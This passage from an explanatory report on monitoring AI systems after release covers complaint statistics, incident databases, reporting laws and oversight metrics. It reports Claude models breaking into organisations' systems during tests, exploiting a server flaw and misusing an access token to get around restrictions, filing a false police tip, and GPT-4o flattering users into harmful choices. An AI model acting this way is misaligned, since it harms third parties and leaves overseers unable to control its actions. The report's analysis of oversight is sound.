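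Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors at a large US hospital system used the program in 50,123 appointments. Fifty-five of these doctors left written feedback, covering 467 appointments, or less than 1%. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the rest by meaning.

The largest group of comments, 72 (18.5%), described medication errors such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for reducing a dose gradually. Other comments reported invented diagnoses, or statements the program had attributed to the wrong person. The hospital can use these findings to decide what to check.

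The 18.5% is a share of complaints, not of notes. Doctors reported medication problems in about 0.14% of appointments, but that isn't the error rate either, because a doctor can correct a note without reporting it. Dai and colleagues say their results signal that safety problems exist but don't measure how common those problems are.

One person can also skew the feedback. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine and seems to reflect a single specialist who commented often. The group still appeared when the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments. The program may handle sleep medicine badly, or one sleep specialist may be more diligent than everyone else. The hospital could find out which by checking a random sample of notes from several clinics.

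The patients, whose treatment depends on the notes, did not give feedback. Some would notice a wrong diagnosis that a busy doctor had missed.

### False, coordinated and missing reports

A small number of fake complaints can create a false pattern. Suppose people over 50 file 20 of 100 genuine complaints, in line with their share of applicants. Adding 34 fake ones in their name doubles their share of complaints to about 40%. A company could also use fake complaints to hide a real pattern. If people over 50 file 40 of 100 genuine complaints, adding 100 fake ones in the name of younger applicants lowers the older group's share to 20%.

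Coordinated complaints can mislead even when every one is true. The basic test assumes that reports arrive independently, but a union might ask all its members in one hospital to complain in the same week. This is legitimate, and the administrator should record the union's request so that the surge isn't mistaken for a change in the tool.

The CFPB's experience shows how hard it is to tell abuse of a complaint system from a real problem. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 350,000 in 2019, and that 88% of them concerned credit reports and similar records. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the agency partly blames language models and AI agents for helping people send "duplicative and spurious" complaints. In June 2026 the CFPB also blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers, and said it could not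 rely on the data to reflect consumers' actual experiences.

Consumer advocates think the agency exaggerates the abuse. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) cites a 2024 CFPB finding that only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints might have come from an unauthorised third party.

The 2025 figures don't settle the dispute. Companies returned about 8% of the complaints they received as suspected fraud, but one credit bureau returned more than 90% of those. It may have attracted more fraudulent complaints than other companies, or it may have been quicker to call complaints fraudulent. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as corrections, in 40% of credit-reporting cases, which suggests that many complaints were justified. But the CFPB later found that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief.

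The agency now requires people who open an online account to verify an email address and a phone number. People must also attest that their complaint is true and give identifying details, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. These checks make fake complaints harder to send, but an NCLC press release (2026) includes the objection that the agency's changes "will scare people away from making complaints". Both effects are likely. Losing genuine complainants damages the ratio test most when the checks deter some groups more than others. For example, older applicants might struggle with two-step verification, and migrants might fear giving their names.

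A hospital can measure such differences by reviewing a random sample of rejected applications, including those of people who never complained. The review would show whom the tool misjudged, and the hospital could then check which of those people had complained. The sample also gives a direct estimate of each group's error rate, so reviewing one is a good next step after any flag.

### Unknown populations and privacy

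The ratio test also depends on knowing who uses a system or is subject to it. If people over 50 make up 30% of applicants rather than the assumed 20%, their 40% of complaints gives a ratio of 1.33, not 2. A hospital may know roughly how old its applicants are, but a union usually doesn't. For a general chatbot, an outside group may not even know how many users there are, let alone their ages. Populations also change. If the hospital starts a campaign to recruit experienced nurses, complaints from people over 50 will rise even if the tool treats everyone the same. The administrator can update the shares if someone supplies the figures.

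The administrator needs the same details about complainants, and many people prefer not to give them. Only 10% of the complaints the CFPB received in 2025 included the person's age. A test for age bias would have to rely on those complaints, and people who volunteer their age may differ from those who don't. VAERS reports did not include race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues could not test for differences by either.

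Collecting more detail can reveal who complained. A report from a Deaf nurse over 50 who trained in Manila could identify that nurse to the hospital, even without a name. An outside administrator could keep the individual reports and give the hospital only totals for groups above a minimum size. This protects complainants, but it hides the smallest groups, which the test is already slow to detect.

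### Why news-based databases can't give rates

Public incident databases are one possible source of reports. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. Volunteers send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories automatically, and it may count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart.

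The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If the count doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, AI may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be covering its harms twice as much. The databases also cover thousands of different systems, so they can't provide the population figures that the ratio test needs.

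Many harms never reach a newspaper. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm enters the database only if someone notices it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and tells someone who reports it, and the database then finds and accepts the report. The nurse's case would probably be missed because no one would recognise AI as the cause.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, and none included a child's own account. Slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event for a journalist to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that media coverage may also decline as AI becomes routine, which could make a growing problem appear to shrink.

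Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases with an estimate of how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, only six of which described individual cases. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimated that there were 2.4 million conversations with these harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which people sought support tripled, from an estimated 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%.

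These estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's rates to every chatbot, and probably too high because OpenAI measured bad responses on especially challenging conversations. But even if the estimate for 2025 is a hundred times too high, 40,000 conversations went wrong, and the database contains almost none of them.

Driverless cars allow a more direct check, because companies testing them in California must report every collision and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123. The paper also used each source separately to classify every month by the level and trend of risk. The two sets of classifications agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

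The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervisor. But a count of incidents doesn't account for miles driven. Recorded incidents stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while the companies drove more miles, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant.

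An incident database can show that a kind of harm is possible, which is enough for a tool like RiskLens that helps developers think of risks. To estimate how common the harm is, researchers also need to know how often people use the system, and for most AI products only the companies have that number.

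## Monitoring and correcting a system after release

The company that runs an AI system can count both its uses and its failures without waiting for complaints. According to the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the purpose of post-market monitoring is to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. To serve that purpose, a developer has to decide what would make it act, as well as collect data.

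### Indicators, thresholds and the power to act

Suppose 40 hospitals are about to start using the applicant-ranking tool. They and the developer could first agree on a plan like this one.

| Indicator | Threshold | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread diplomas in a weekly sample of 100 résumés from nurses who trained abroad | Six or more | Recruiters read every résumé from this group | Hospital's head of recruitment |
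| Interview rate for nurses who trained abroad | Falls by a fifth in three months | Hospital reviews the rejected applications | Hospital's equality officer |
| Upheld complaints | Two with the same cause | Developer looks for other applicants with the same problem | Developer's head of complaints |
| Replacement of the underlying model | Any | Developer repeats the tests it ran before release | Developer's head of safety |

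A lower threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. If the tool normally misreads 2% of these diplomas, a threshold of six causes a false alarm about once every 15 months. If an update raises the error rate to 6%, the sample reaches that threshold in 56% of weeks. A threshold of four would be reached in 86% of weeks, but it would also cause a false alarm about every seven weeks, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

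The people in the last column need the power to act without asking whoever is responsible for sales. They also need options short of switching the system off, such as hiding the scores while recruiters keep using the list of applicants. EU law distinguishes two stronger measures. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching new customers, and a recall takes it out of service where customers already have it. Only a recall would protect applicants at the 40 hospitals that already have the ranking tool.

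Before changing the tool, investigators should save the model version, the résumés and the recruiters' records, because a quick fix can destroy evidence. They can then look for the cause, tell the affected applicants and report the incident to the authorities if the law requires it. The developer also has to correct its forecast. If the developer predicted that the tool would misread 2% of diplomas and it actually misreads 6%, other estimates from the same tests may also be too low.

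### Searching millions of conversations

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an early method for studying how people use a chatbot without having staff read their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. A program groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few people, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before staff see them.

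Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to find networks of accounts producing spam, and to discover that its safety filters were wrongly flagging job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés. But as Dai and colleagues point out, a collection of all chats provides different information from reports by people who think something went wrong. A group of chats titled "advice on nursing applications" could contain good or terrible advice. Clio also hides small groups to protect privacy, so if the minimum were 500 people, a fault affecting 200 nurses would not appear.

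AI companies now also search for specific kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI has a language model grade samples of real conversations, and used this method to check its deployment simulations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can intervene while a model is working. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it for its own tests, not for customers' conversations.

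In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations didn't notice the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, so a complaint channel would have missed most of these incidents.

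A small sample of test runs would probably have missed the three incidents Anthropic found. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. For a 95% chance of including at least one, Anthropic would have had to examine about 55,000 runs.

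Even the full search left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while preparing files for METR, an outside research group, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

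A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, so some automation is unavoidable. But as a reviewer, Claude may overlook the same mistakes it makes as an agent. Anthropic could measure this by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds. The four it found again are a start, but too few for a reliable detection rate.

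### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

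The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

Users exposed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days of the update. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or supported the belief that the earth is flat. Other people invented absurd prompts to see what the model would praise, which was a kind of informal red teaming. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

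OpenAI then changed its release checks. It promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the user trial went well, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to test for sycophancy directly and to let volunteers try some updates early. The first promise matters most, because it lets testers stop a release over a problem they can't yet measure.

Slower changes get less attention than the flattery did. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit that found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. The posts could not show whether GPT-4o caused the trend or how many users it involved, but they would have given OpenAI a reason to check its own data. A year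 after the release, the company called the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice one of the biggest lessons of the sycophancy episode.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The website contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

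Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, though its own report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had known nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The form had no name or contact details, so the police could hardly have traced it to an AI company.

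Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several other cases. Claude Mythos Preview used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", because Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. The police tip was different because no restriction was blocking the model, and Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. So training a model to stop at obstacles might not prevent another false tip.

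Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but only because it was marked as spam. A more convincing tip might have led detectives to an innocent person's home.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. Testing on those cases is a sensible minimum, but the designers already knew them, so the tools also need testing on new ones. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, and said they showed the need for independent verification.

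### Which incidents companies must report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to write a monitoring plan. Throughout a system's life, they must collect and analyse data on how well it works, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both articles appear to have applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for those systems.

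Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, those trained with the most computing power.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | National authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days |
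| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start date | In practice, December 2027 (August 2028 for AI inside products) | August 2025 | January 2026 |

The EU definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the AI system causes the harm indirectly. The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on reporting, but did not release a draft until that September. The original AI Act also called for a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the Commission later proposed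 non-binding guidance instead.

SB 53 is much narrower. It covers four kinds of incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
2. a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
3. a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
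4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The tool's misreading of the nurse's diploma would not count under SB 53. It might count under the EU rules if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, but not if it was an ordinary mistake that cost her an interview. GPT-4o's flattery would fall outside SB 53, and would count in the EU only if it led to something like serious harm to someone's health. The false police tip probably meets neither definition. Stereotypes, declining skills and growing dependence on a chatbot would also usually fall outside both, since they rarely come from a single incident. So would pollution from a data centre's turbines. The EU definition includes serious environmental harm, but only if it comes from an incident or malfunction of the AI system, and turbines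 pollute even when the system works perfectly.

The EU's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems start when a company learns of an incident, and the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the incident is discovered. A 15-day deadline would therefore not have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the police tip. A company that monitors badly also has fewer incidents to report. The EU partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for problems, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for everyday social harms.

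### Utah's prescribing pilot

An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit under a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review prescriptions after the AI issues them, and later they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

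Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but the later stages can reveal a pattern and protect future patients. The table shows how likely each stage is to include no unsafe prescriptions. The last column assumes that doctors check 20 prescriptions a week for a year.

| True rate of unsafe prescriptions | First 100 | First 500 | Weekly samples, 1,040 in total |
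|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The staged plan therefore catches common mistakes well but rare ones poorly. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and one is unsafe, a weekly sample of 20 will take 50 weeks on average to include an unsafe one. By then, about 50 patients will have received an unsafe prescription.

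Doctors could improve the odds by choosing some prescriptions deliberately, without reading more in total. For example, doctors usually advise against retinoid creams during pregnancy. If these creams are on the AI's list and 2% of patients are pregnant, a random weekly sample of 20 prescriptions will include one for a pregnant patient only about one week in three. It would be safer to check every prescription for pregnant patients and sample the rest.

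### Reviewers who approve by habit

These calculations assume that a doctor who sees an unsafe prescription will notice the problem, which is optimistic, especially after several hundred safe ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

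At a true rate of 1 unsafe prescription in 1,000, the chance of finding none in a year of weekly samples would rise from 35% to 59% if Utah's doctors caught only half of the unsafe prescriptions they saw. An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the review queue. The planted prescriptions must never reach a patient. An approval after three seconds is little better than no review, so reviewers could also write down their own choice before they see the AI's, as the person who reviews the nurse's application should, even though this takes longer.

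### Harms outside the logs

A prescription can look correct when the doctor checks it and still cause a rash two weeks later. Nolla would learn about the rash only if the patient got in touch or someone asked, so a short follow-up message may reveal more than checking the prescription again. Similarly, the ranking tool's records include the nurse's score but not the year she spent out of work.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A nurse who becomes suspicious after a year of rejections could therefore find that a hospital has lawfully deleted the logs of the earliest ones. Keeping everyone's data for years would help her, but it would also give hackers more to steal and make it easier to misuse old applications. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample for longer under strict access rules, along with the records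 of anyone who has complained.

Monitoring reduces people's privacy even if nobody misuses the data. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may stop if they believe a company employee could read the conversation. Checking a hospital's hiring system for discrimination may also require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin, that the hospital would otherwise have no reason to collect. Group totals are enough to show that a group's interview rate has fallen. Investigators need individual records only after they find such a fall, and should see only the relevant ones.

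### Pressure to keep a system running

Withdrawing a system affects all its customers at once, and many of them may like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored paying customers' access to the old model within days. If a company withdraws a model because it encourages emotional reliance, the strongest resistance will probably come from the people who rely on it most.

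Governments can force a developer to withdraw a model after release. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down all access to two models in response to a government order, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*. Anthropic objected that a narrow finding about bypassing a model's safeguards should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Traders Union's *Anthropic suspends AI model access after U.S. security order* reports that the company wanted such decisions to follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The argument for a clear process is strong, but the number of users is a weaker argument against a recall, because a fault in a popular model also exposes more people to harm.

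Companies find it easier to stop work that customers don't see. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily halted some training and cybersecurity tests after the break-ins. A developer can make a released system easier to withdraw by keeping the previous version ready to use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The hospitals need a fallback too, because if they have dismissed the recruiters who used to read applications, they will be reluctant to switch off the ranking whatever the monitoring shows.

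### Measuring whether oversight works

Three measures would show whether oversight is working:

- **Time to detection** runs from the first harmful event, not the first report, until someone responsible recognises the problem.
- **Time to correction** runs from then until the harm has stopped and the people affected have had an answer or remedy.
- **Recurrence** is how often the same kind of failure happens again after the fix, relative to the number of uses.

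The table applies the first two to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident | Time to detection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | About two days | OpenAI restored the old version about two days later |
| False police tip | 72 days | Anthropic told the police 9 days later |
| January break-in during a cybersecurity test | About seven months | Anthropic widened its search and notified those affected |

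OpenAI's times are impressive, but restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already stopped taking their medication, so the correction was incomplete by the stricter definition. Comparing the companies on these figures would also be unfair, because millions of people saw GPT-4o's answers, while nobody outside Anthropic could have recognised the police tip.

A company's average time to detect faults can mislead, because it includes only the faults that someone eventually found. If a company detects ten faults in a day each and never notices an eleventh, its average is still one day. Planting faults deliberately helps, because the company then knows how many there are and when each one began. The company should also publish the number of uses it monitored, so that outsiders can tell whether it found fewer incidents because the system became safer or because it checked fewer uses.

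Slow detection can also make a problem more likely to recur. All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests built by the same partner. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the other three involved different models, including the later Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic had found the January break-in within a week and corrected the partner's setup, it could probably have prevented the break-ins by those later models.
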